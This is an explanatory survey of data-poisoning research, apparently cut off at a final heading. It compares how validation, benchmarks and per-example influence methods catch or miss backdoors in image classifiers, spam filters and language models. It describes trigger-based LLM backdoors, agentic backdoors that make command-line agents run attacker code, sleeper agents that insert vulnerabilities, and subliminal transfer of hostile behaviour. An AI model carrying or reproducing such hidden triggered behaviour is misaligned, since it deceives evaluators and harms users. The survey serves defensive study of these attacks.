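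The experiment measured fragility by the smallest disturbance that changes the network's answer, as a percentage of the size of the image, averaged over the validation images. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, a ResNet18 network scored 72% whether or not its training data was poisoned. Poisoning reduced the average disturbance found by one search method from 0.28% to 0.09%, about a third of its original size.

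Accuracy fell by at most one percentage point on TinyImageNet for all three networks tested, but by four to seven points on the house numbers and five to fourteen on CIFAR-10. The largest drop, from 89% to 75%, was for a network called VGG16. An owner who knew what CIFAR-10 score to expect would have noticed the drop. The attack also needs much more poison than a backdoor. In an earlier version of the study, *Deferred Poisoning* (2024), the attack began to affect VGG16 when 40% of the training images were poisoned and did serious harm at 60%.

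The simplest additional measurement is accuracy on validation images with random noise added. On CIFAR-10, one common kind of noise lowered an unpoisoned VGG16's accuracy from 89% to 80%, and a poisoned one's from 75% to 45%. Some unpoisoned networks are fragile too. The same noise lowered an unpoisoned ResNet18's accuracy from 81% to 60%, and a poisoned one's from 76% to 41%. The owner therefore needs a clean network for comparison, or the poisoned network's drop might seem typical. He et al. compared accuracy under noise only on CIFAR-10, where the lower ordinary validation accuracy was already some warning, so the test's value on TinyImageNet is less certain.

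An owner who has the weights could also measure the curvature of the loss, which is the reason for the fragility. For a small disturbance h to an input x, the change in the loss is approximately

ℓ(x + h) − ℓ(x) ≈ ∇ℓ(x)ᵀh + ½ hᵀHh

Here ∇ℓ(x) is the slope of the loss at x, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the slope changes in each direction. The slope is usually small at an input the network has learned well, so the second term matters most. If H is large in some direction, a small disturbance in that direction can raise the loss sharply even though the loss at x is normal, and ordinary validation misses this because it records only the loss at x.

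He and colleagues illustrate the effect by adding noise to a single image 1,000 times. The loss mostly rose by between 0 and 2 in the clean network and by between 0 and 8 in the poisoned one. Computing the whole Hessian took about 8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, so 1,000 validation images would take more than two hours. A shortcut that measures curvature in one direction took about 0.008 seconds per image, so the same 1,000 would take about eight seconds. They didn't test noise or curvature as a detector, so they give no false-positive rates.

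Neither the smallest effective disturbance nor clean accuracy would be a reliable test for backdoors. In experiments by He and colleagues, five kinds of backdoor were planted in VGG16 on CIFAR-10. The smallest effective disturbance fell from 1.19% to between 0.64% and 1.01%, compared with 0.32% for deferred poisoning. Clean accuracy fell from 89% to between 83% and 87%.

### Choosing the penalty with trusted data

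Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tuned regularisation on trusted data, and their experiments show how much the choice of validation data can matter before a model is finished. They used three two-class problems: the digits 0 and 8, pictures of trousers and pullovers, and the aeroplanes and frogs from CIFAR-10. Each had 5,000 training examples and a separate trusted set of 500 (1,000 for the aeroplanes and frogs). Poison replaced up to 35% of the training examples. They averaged the error on separate test images over ten random splits.

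For logistic regression, they compared the tuned penalty with no penalty and with two fixed ones. Test error rose sharply with the poison rate both without a penalty and with one set by five-fold cross-validation on clean data. A very strong fixed penalty limited the rise but lowered accuracy when there was no poison, especially for the aeroplanes and frogs. The tuned penalty gave an error close to the unpenalised model's when there was no poison, and close to the strong penalty's when there was a lot.

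Cross-validation did badly here even with clean data, because it chose a penalty suited to a training set without poison. In practice, an owner would have to cross-validate the suspect pool. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue, without running this comparison, that every split would then have poison in both its training and validation parts, and that the owner would get no benefit from the trusted examples.

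Small neural networks gave similar results, and tuning on trusted data helped them more than it helped logistic regression. A larger trusted set was not always better, partly because the simulated attacker knew its contents and could use them to design more effective poison. When the penalty was tuned, smaller trusted sets gave lower test errors on the digits and clothing but higher errors on the aeroplanes and frogs.

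### The scores side by side

The table gives the main results for which there are figures. "Clean" validation data means images without any poison.

| Experiment | Poison rate | Validation data | Accuracy without poison | Accuracy with poison | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, MNIST, small network (Gu and colleagues) | 10% was enough | Clean | 99.50% | 99.52% | 99.4% attack success |
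| Backdoor, US road signs, yellow sticker (Gu and colleagues) | Not reported | Clean | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% attack success |
| Backdoor, one person's face, DeepID (Chen and colleagues) | 0.0008% | Clean | 97.83% | 97.50–97.85% | 100% attack success |
| Backdoor, faint pattern, DeepID (Chen and colleagues) | 0.02% | Clean | 97.83% | 97.82% | 97.43% attack success |
| MetaPoison, CIFAR-10, ResNet20 (Huang and colleagues) | 0.5% and 5% | Clean | About 80% | About 80% | Target misclassified in some runs at 0.5%, nearly all at 5% |
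| Unlearnable examples, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Huang and colleagues) | 100% | Clean | 94.77% | 19.93% | The loss of accuracy itself |
| Unlearnable examples, CIFAR-10 (Zhu and colleagues) | 100% | Split of the altered pool | – | 99.98–100% | 10–15% accuracy on clean images |
| Deferred poisoning, TinyImageNet, ResNet18 (He and colleagues) | 100% | Clean | 72% | 72% | Smallest effective disturbance falls from 0.28% to 0.09% |
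| Deferred poisoning, CIFAR-10, VGG16 (He and colleagues) | 100% | Clean | 89% | 75% | Accuracy under noise is 45%, compared with 80% for the clean network |

Validation on clean data exposed poisoning meant to lower overall accuracy, most obviously the unlearnable examples. It missed the targeted attacks and gave at most a weak sign of the backdoors, which an owner could have recognized only by comparison with a clean model. It revealed deferred poisoning on CIFAR-10 and the house-number dataset to an owner who knew what score to expect, but not on TinyImageNet. Validation on examples held out from the suspect pool missed even the unlearnable examples. It can still expose a general loss of accuracy when only a small part of the pool is poisoned, because most of the held-out examples are then clean.

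## Experiments on language models: normal benchmark scores after poisoning

Developers rarely run k-fold cross-validation on large language models because each fold needs its own training run. Most of the training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens. Five-fold cross-validation would then take five runs on 208 billion tokens each, or four times the work of training the model once.

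A single holdout set is much cheaper. For a language model, the score is the average loss per token:

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of held-out tokens and p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions on subjects such as science and common sense, and safety tests, which count how often the model refuses harmful requests. Both resemble a trusted set, because people usually write them separately from the training text. They also share its weakness, since they are unlikely to contain the trigger.

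### 250 documents in a growing corpus

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether larger training sets dilute poison. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. This came to about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

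Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and turned into gibberish after a trigger phrase. To test a model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of held-out text, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, and it is high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

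The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. The mixture formula shows how little they can change the held-out loss. Log loss has no upper limit, so the calculation needs an assumption about the loss on poisoned text. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over 200,000 possible tokens has a loss of ln 200,000, or about 12, on each one. Suppose, generously, that the loss on a poisoned token is 20 higher than on an ordinary one. The poison then raises the average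 loss of the 13-billion-parameter model by

0.0000016 × 20 ≈ 0.00003

on a total of perhaps 2 or 3. For the smallest model the figure is 0.0007. As with the spam filter, a successful attack should give the slightly better score, because a model that expects gibberish after the trigger predicts the poisoned documents better.

A holdout set would probably contain no poison. If the developer held out 10 million of the 260 billion tokens at random, the chance of including one of the 250 poisoned documents would be about 1%. Five-fold cross-validation wouldn't help much, since each of the five models would still train on about 200 poisoned documents.

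### Benchmarks, refusals and the choice of comparison

Souly and colleagues measured benchmark scores on models that they had poisoned using less compute. One was Pythia-6.9B. Its developers had published partly trained versions, so the researchers could resume training from a point near the end. They trained the model on poisoned data that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. On eight benchmarks, the poisoned model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

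They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, on 1,000 further examples. In 100 of these, a harmful request ended with a trigger and received a harmful answer. The model then refused every harmful test request that had no trigger, so it would have scored perfectly on a safety test without the trigger, but it complied with 96% of the harmful requests that had one.

Its benchmark scores did change, as the table shows. Each comes from 100 questions, so the standard error is up to five percentage points.

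| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned without poison | Fine-tuned with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76% | 58% | 69% |

Fine-tuning lowered all the scores, partly because the models stopped answering with just the letter of an option. But the model trained without poison lost more than the poisoned one. An owner would see a large drop when comparing the poisoned model with the original and an improvement when comparing it with a clean fine-tuned model, but neither comparison would reveal the backdoor.

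In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the dataset. When Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German, the attack success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 in total.

### What later training removes

Producing gibberish is a modest harm, and anyone who came across the trigger would notice the gibberish at once. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They did not show that such a backdoor survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In their trials, further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor in Pythia. Fine-tuning on examples that answered German questions in English almost eliminated it, and 100 such examples brought the attack success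 rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour that did survive. They built agents that carry out requests by running commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent download and run a program from an attacker-controlled address. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining corpus, then put each model through three stages of clean training, ending with reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

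The experiment used two triggers. One was a rare string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's own request. After all the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the attacker's command for 92.7% of requests with such a path and 10.5% of those with the rare string. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts ran the command, so the rate for a single attempt is lower.

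Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After the final stage, the poisoned models chose the right first word of a command in 67.2% of test tasks and the whole command in 11.5%, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the clean model. The poisoned models never ran the attacker's command on this test.

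The file-path trigger is rare only in general test sets. A company whose name appeared in the trigger could expose the backdoor by testing the agent on its own staff's requests and checking which commands the agent ran. This test would not work for the rare string.

Hu and colleagues' results also suggest that the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every attack. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many, their agent ran the command for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% in the corresponding run with a 0.1% poison rate. The lower-rate runs used one random seed each, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the amount of poison an attacker needs depends on the behaviour and on the later training.

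Earlier evidence on whether backdoors survive later training was mixed. Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others in which pretraining backdoors that made models output gibberish survived, while those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. They also describe the "sleeper agent" models of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to have hidden behaviours, such as inserting vulnerabilities into code when a trigger was present. These backdoors survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models, and the models did as well as ordinary ones on benchmarks. Because Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment doesn't show how much poison an outsider would need. The models are still useful for testing audits, because their builders know the trigger and the behaviour that an audit should find.

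### Does a larger model resist poison?

The studies found different effects of model size, partly because they varied different things. Souly and colleagues increased model size and clean data together, and the attack worked about equally well at every size. Hu and colleagues increased model size while keeping the data fixed, and attack success with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. The two results are compatible if larger models learn more from each poisoned document while extra clean text slightly weakens the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest this explanation, citing Bowen and colleagues (2024), who found larger models more susceptible.

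*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) found no clear effect of size across 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models were already trained and came from five families, so they also differed in design and earlier training. None of the studies suggests that larger size protects a model, but none poisoned the pretraining of a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

### Harm without a trigger

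Some poison works without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to the training data of language models. According to the summary in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a poison rate of 0.001% increased harmful answers to adversarial prompts by 4.8%. Scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. Detecting a rise of that size would require a large set of medical questions, a reliable way to judge the answers, and a clean model for comparison.

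Alber and colleagues also built a check on the model's answers. It compares the medical claims in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. The check needs neither the training data nor the weights. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. (The reported F1 score, which combines these two numbers, is 85.7%, whereas the numbers themselves give 86.3%, so one of the figures is slightly wrong.)

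If harmful answers were rarer in normal use than in the test, a smaller share of the check's flags would be correct. If half the test answers were harmful, the check's false-positive rate would be about 21%. In that case, if only 1% of answers in normal use were harmful, about 4% of its flags would be correct. The check could then help a person decide which answers to review, but it would block too many good ones if it ran unsupervised.

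Sun and colleagues tied the unwanted behaviour to an entire task. In their main experiment, the poison made the model include something the attacker had chosen, such as the word "Guatemala" or any year, when it wrote a poem from a title. They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 ordinary examples from 20 other tasks and 10 poisoned ones. The attack's success rate averaged 38.8% across all models and settings, and it exceeded 70% for 11 of the 12 models in their most vulnerable setting. On other tasks, the chosen words appeared in only 0.47% of answers on average.

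Benchmarks didn't reveal the problem because they don't include requests for poems. On three standard benchmarks, the poisoned models' scores differed from the original models' by an average of one percentage point, and the poisoned models scored higher in 16 of 36 comparisons. Examples held out from the fine-tuning data wouldn't reveal the problem either, since they come from the same poisoned pool.

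An owner who read a few dozen of the model's poems would probably notice the references to Guatemala. A broader target, such as any year, is harder to spot. The ten poisoned examples for that target contained seven different years, but the models used an average of 39, most of which never appeared in the poison. Some poems would mention a year or an animal even without poisoning, so an owner would need poems from a clean model for comparison.

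Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On three models, average attack success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when Sun and colleagues trained all the weights. But the full training used a learning rate one tenth as high, and Souly and colleagues found that attacks need more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. The training method may therefore account for only part of the difference.

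### Behaviour that never appears in the training text

The experiments described so far leave evidence in the data, such as gibberish after a phrase or poems about Guatemala. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted a response that appears nowhere in the training text. They intended the method as protection for dataset owners, who could plant a secret prompt and response and later test whether somebody else's model had trained on their data.

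Bouaziz and colleagues searched for text that did not contain the secret prompt and response but would move a model's weights in nearly the same direction during training as that pair would. To test a model, they gave it the secret prompt and checked whether each token of the secret response was among its 20 most likely predictions. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a randomly chosen token has a 20/49,136 chance (about 0.04%) of being among them, so even a few matches are unlikely to be due to chance. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on data that was less than 0.005% poison, the probability of getting at least as many matches by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

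On each of six benchmarks, every poisoned version of that model scored within 1.6 percentage points of the clean one. One of the six, a broad knowledge test called MMLU, was uninformative because all the models, including the clean one, scored around 25%, which is what random guessing would give on its four-option questions.

Searching the data for the secret response would find nothing. The poison was still easy to detect because the method used to generate it had produced incoherent strings of words. A standard text-quality classifier rated every poisoned passage as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to disguise the passages, so the result doesn't show how well such filters would work against disguised ones.

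### Traits passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, even the individual examples look harmless. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, first described the effect, in which one model picks up a trait from another by training on its output, though the output has nothing to do with the trait. They published further results in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). The main experiment had four steps:

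1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to favour owls.
2. Have it continue lists of numbers.
3. Remove every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers that remain.

The student was GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. It named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before training on the numbers and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. Accuracy on MMLU fell by four percentage points, which the model's owner could easily attribute to fine-tuning on only numbers.

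In a more worrying version, Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that gave harmful answers after fine-tuning on insecure code. They also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the control models' rate. When the teacher instead wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems, and a filter removed wrong answers and any sign of bad intent, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for controls.

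Filtering failed because the signal was not in the meaning of the text. When Cloud and colleagues put the same examples in GPT-4.1 nano's prompt instead of training on them, its preferences did not change. Students built on a different model from the teacher's generally did not acquire the trait either. A held-out set of the teacher's numbers would not help detect the trait, because a student scores better on it by imitating the teacher more closely.

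Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the effect. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step t that reduces some loss, for example one that is low when the model favours owls. On any input, this step changes the teacher's outputs by about Jt, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student learns to copy those outputs by minimising squared error, its first step is approximately s = cJᵀJt, for some positive number c. The inner product of the two steps is

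t · s = c ‖Jt‖² ≥ 0

The student's weights therefore move partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, and the student's owl loss normally falls too. This holds for any input, including a request for numbers. The argument requires the two models to start with the same weights, which fits the failure to pass traits between unrelated models. It covers only the direction of the change, not its size, so the effect could be too small to notice.

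Later experiments suggest that it often is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested publicly available models and found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at intermediate numbers of added weights and depended heavily on the prompt. In one case, a student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training examples, but in only 12.9% without them. Llama 3.1 showed no effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it isn't clear whether the GPT-4.1 results also depend on LoRA.

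The model must also be able to express the trait easily. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared the effect with steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. When steering could not make the model favour an animal, such as the raccoon or the giraffe, students did not pick up that preference either. The vectors also predicted another model's output less reliably than the output of the model they came from, which helps explain why traits rarely pass between different models.

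*Beyond Owls* (2026) extended the effect beyond favourite animals. Students acquired a backdoor, became better at counting letters and tended to cheat on agent tasks, though the results were sensitive to the set-up. An attacker who relied on this channel would therefore need to know, or guess, which model the victim would train and how.

An auditor who has the right model can detect some of the signal. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers traced most of it to a few "divergence tokens", the positions where teachers with different traits would have produced different tokens. Leaving these out of training mostly stopped the trait from transferring. Other researchers recovered a teacher's trait from its output by searching for the prompt that best explained the data.

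## Experiments that score each training example by its effect on predictions

A validation score averages over many examples, so a few poisoned ones hardly change it. An auditor with access to the training data can instead estimate how the model's predictions would change without each example. Retraining without the example is the most direct test but, like leave-one-out cross-validation, it takes one training run per example. Most methods use a substitute that takes less computation, and they differ in which predictions they check.

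### Testing one email at a time

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, proposed a test called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). It suits an organisation that regularly retrains its spam filter on new mail. For each new message Q, the owner takes these steps:

1. Draw 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing mail.
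2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus Q.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with new draws, five times in all, and average the counts.
5. Reject Q if the average harm is above a threshold.

A single training message can have a visible effect when there are only 20 others, but it usually would not in a filter trained on 10,000 messages.

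Nelson and colleagues tested RONI on dictionary attacks, which add spam messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to the training mail. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, one version of the attack made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages.

RONI caught all the attack emails and flagged none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack email reduced the number of legitimate validation messages that the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8, out of about 25, while each ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 120 messages puts the false-positive rate below about 2.5%. Ordinary validation would also have revealed this attack, but it would not have identified the messages responsible.

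RONI failed against a focused attack, which aims to block one particular future email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the email is likely to use. RONI could not distinguish these messages from ordinary spam because it measures each message's harm by an average over a validation set of ordinary mail, which doesn't include the targeted email.

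This kind of test also assumes a filter already trained on clean data and a separate labelled validation set, as Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes Spam Filters*. If 5% of the existing mail is poisoned, a random draw of 20 messages has a 64% chance of including at least one poisoned message. The filter trained without Q may then already have the fault the test is meant to detect.

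### Examples that do harm only together

Suppose a filter gives an email a score of 1 and blocks it if the score falls below 0. If each poisoned example lowers the score by 0.05, adding any one of them leaves it at 0.95, so testing the examples one at a time doesn't reveal the problem. Adding 21 of them together lowers the score to −0.05, and the filter blocks the email.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents a targeted clean-label attack that exploits this weakness. Each poisoned example is correctly labeled and only slightly resembles the target, and the simulated attacker discards any example that would do noticeable harm by itself.

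They also designed a targeted version of RONI, called tRONI, for an owner who already knows of one misclassified input. It trains small classifiers that get this input right, adds one suspect example to each training set, and retrains. It rejects the example if too large a share of the retrained classifiers get the input wrong. It makes several passes through the data, lowering the threshold each time. This focuses the test on the known misclassified input, but tRONI still adds suspect examples one at a time.

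Micromodels are another defence in the comparison. The owner divides the training data into separate time periods, trains a small model on each period, and has all the models vote on every training example. A brief attack affects only a few of the models, so the others can outvote them. The method needs reliable dates, and an attacker who spreads the poison over many periods would defeat it.

The table shows what share of successful attacks each defence undid.

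| Task | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Undone by RONI | Undone by tRONI | Undone by micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising images | 70% | Too slow to run | Too slow to run | No dates available |
| Detecting Android malware | 50% | 0% | 15% | Rejected all the data |
| Predicting which software flaws attackers will exploit | 6% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Predicting data breaches | 34% | Timed out | 20% | 55% |

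The malware results cover only the 97 successful attacks for which RONI finished running. Some of the successful defenses also lowered the classifier's performance. After tRONI cleaned the data on software flaws, the classifier performed only 67% as well as one trained on clean data. Micromodels found the poison in the same dataset but also rejected many genuine examples of exploited flaws, which cut performance to 33%. They worked best on data breaches, where the classifier kept 91% of its clean performance.

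For images, RONI and tRONI would each have required training more than 50,000 neural networks for every threshold. K-fold cross-validation needs only k training runs and also produces a prediction for every example.

### Finding wrong labels with out-of-fold predictions

If an example's out-of-fold prediction disagrees with its label, the label may be wrong. Brodley and Friedl published a filter based on this idea in 1999:

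1. Split the training data into k folds.
2. For each fold, train several different kinds of classifier on the other folds and have each one predict the labels in the fold left out.
3. Flag an example if most of the classifiers disagree with its label. A stricter version requires all of them to disagree.
4. Remove the flagged examples and train the final model on the rest.

The stricter version discards fewer good examples but misses more wrong labels.

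Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues published in 2021, uses the predicted probabilities as well. A probability of 0.6 may be high for a class that the model finds difficult and low for an easy one, so the method gives each class its own threshold:

1. Obtain out-of-fold probabilities for every example and class.
2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples labelled with it. This average is the threshold.
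3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of these as the likely true class.
4. Flag the example if the likely true class differs from the label.

Researchers have used confident learning to find label errors in public test sets.

Six emails are enough to work through both methods by hand. All six contain the same advertisement for pills, and two also contain a joke verse that an attacker uses as a trigger. Each email is its own fold. The arithmetic is simple because the classifier estimates an email's probability of being spam as the share of spam labels among the other emails with exactly the same text.

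| Email | Text | Label | Labels of the matching emails | Out-of-fold probability of spam | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Advertisement | Spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | 2/3 | Kept |
| 2 | Advertisement | Spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | 2/3 | Kept |
| 3 | Advertisement | Spam | 2 spam, 1 legitimate | 2/3 | Kept |
| 4 | Advertisement | Legitimate (a mistake) | 3 spam | 1 | Flagged |
| 5 | Advertisement and verse | Legitimate (poison) | 1 legitimate | 0 | Kept |
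| 6 | Advertisement and verse | Legitimate (poison) | 1 legitimate | 0 | Kept |

The k-fold filter flags email 4 because the classifier predicts "spam" but the label is "legitimate". Emails 5 and 6 pass because training on either one leads the classifier to predict the other's label.

Confident learning gives the same result. The three emails labelled spam have an average spam probability of 2/3, which becomes the threshold for spam. The three labelled legitimate have probabilities of being legitimate of 0, 1 and 1, so the threshold for legitimate mail is also 2/3. Email 4 reaches the spam threshold even though it is labelled legitimate, while emails 5 and 6 reach the threshold for legitimate mail.

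If the attacker had sent only email 5, the classifier would have had no other verse to learn from. A classifier that relied on the rest of the text would have predicted spam, and the filter would have caught the email. Splitting the folds by source would have the same effect if it left out emails 5 and 6 together.

In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 emails are poisoned and the backdoor works every time. A filter using a single kind of classifier would flag the 495 clean emails that the models get wrong and none of the poisoned ones. Removing those 495 would raise the poison rate from 1% to 1.05%. If the models failed to learn the backdoor, the same filter would catch all 100 poisoned emails. Confident learning also assumes that wrong labels depend only on the true class, which is false in a backdoor attack.

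### Influence functions: estimating the effect of removal

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that estimates the effect of removing one example without retraining. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training examples, θ the model's weights, and L(z, θ) the loss on example z. Training finds the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss

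R(θ) = (1/n) Σ L(zᵢ, θ)

Now give one example z a small extra weight w, so that training minimises R(θ) + wL(z, θ). Let Δ be the resulting change in the weights. At the new minimum, the slope must be zero:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + w∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

The symbol ∇ means the vector of slopes with respect to the weights. For a small change, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately ∇R(θ̂) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R, this time for the weights instead of the input. Since θ̂ is a minimum, ∇R(θ̂) is zero. Dropping terms that contain both w and Δ leaves

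HΔ + w∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −wH⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z corresponds to w = −1/n. The loss on some other input z_t, with a chosen answer, then changes by approximately

∇L(z_t, θ̂)ᵀΔ ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z_t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

If z_t pairs an input with a bad answer the model gave, a large positive value means that removing z would make that answer less likely, so z helped cause it.

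A simple average shows how close the approximation can be. Suppose ten numbers have a mean of 5, and one of them is 14. The mean is the θ that minimises the average of ½(θ − z)², so H is 1 and the slope for 14 is 5 − 14 = −9. The formula predicts that removing 14 will change the mean by −9/10, or −0.9. The true change is −1, because the other nine numbers have a mean of 4.

Koh and Liang used influence functions to trace the errors of a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. They had removed most of the children from the training data, leaving three who had returned and one who had not, so the model was often wrong about children. When they calculated how much each of the roughly 20,000 training patients influenced one wrong prediction, these four children ranked highest, and each was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient.

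"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" also tests a version that doesn't need a bad prediction to start from. This version scores each training example by estimating how much the loss on that example would rise if it were removed. In a test on a spam dataset with 4,147 training emails, 10% of the labels were flipped at random, and a simulated reviewer checked the emails with the highest scores first. This found the flipped labels faster than checking the emails with the highest training loss first or checking in random order. But random errors have little support from other examples. In a backdoor group, removing one email hardly raises its loss because the model still learns the same rule from the others, so this score should have the same weakness as out-of-fold predictions.

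*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the formula assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point, and that inverting H takes a lot of computation for large models. Neural networks do not have a convex loss, but Koh and Liang still found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in a network with only 2,616 weights.

Results on larger networks are worse. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, used influence functions to trace a backdoor like the one in BadNets to the poisoned training examples that caused it. On CIFAR-10, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall (the true-positive rate) were both below 69%. On the larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. Shan and colleagues attribute the poor accuracy to poisoned examples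 working as a group, so that each one has only a small effect.

### Following the gradients, then removing groups

TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, avoids the Hessian by following the steps of training. When a model trains on example z with a step size η, its weights change by −η∇L(z, θ). To a first approximation, the loss on z_t then changes by

−η ∇L(z_t, θ) · ∇L(z, θ)

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the step makes the chosen answer to z_t more likely. TracIn adds up this effect over several saved versions of the model, with weights θ₁, …, θ_m and step sizes η₁, …, η_m:

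score(z, z_t) = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z_t, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

A high score means training on example z pushed the model towards the answer under investigation. The method needs saved versions of the model from the training run, and it still scores examples one at a time.

Shan and colleagues instead developed a method that removes examples in groups. The investigator starts from one misclassified input and the wrong answer, and has the weights and all the training data. The procedure is:

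1. Group the training examples by their effect on the model's weights.
2. Use a fast approximation to retraining, called unlearning, to find groups that were not responsible for the wrong answer.
3. Discard those groups, divide the remaining examples again, and repeat until only the responsible ones are left.

"Poison Forensics: Traceback of Data Poisoning Attacks in Neural Networks" reports tests of its method on six kinds of attack, three with altered labels and three with clean labels, in image recognition and malware detection. Precision was above 98.4% and recall above 96.8% for every attack. The paper emphasises precision because an investigator may use the result to accuse a data supplier. Four existing defences adapted for the same task caught some simple attacks but failed on stronger ones.

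These figures are much better than tRONI's, although the two studies used different attacks and datasets. The method assumes that no more than half the training data is poisoned. It searches only for the poison behind one observed error, so it may leave a second, unrelated backdoor in place. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that many participants train together.

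### Recovering planted examples from language models

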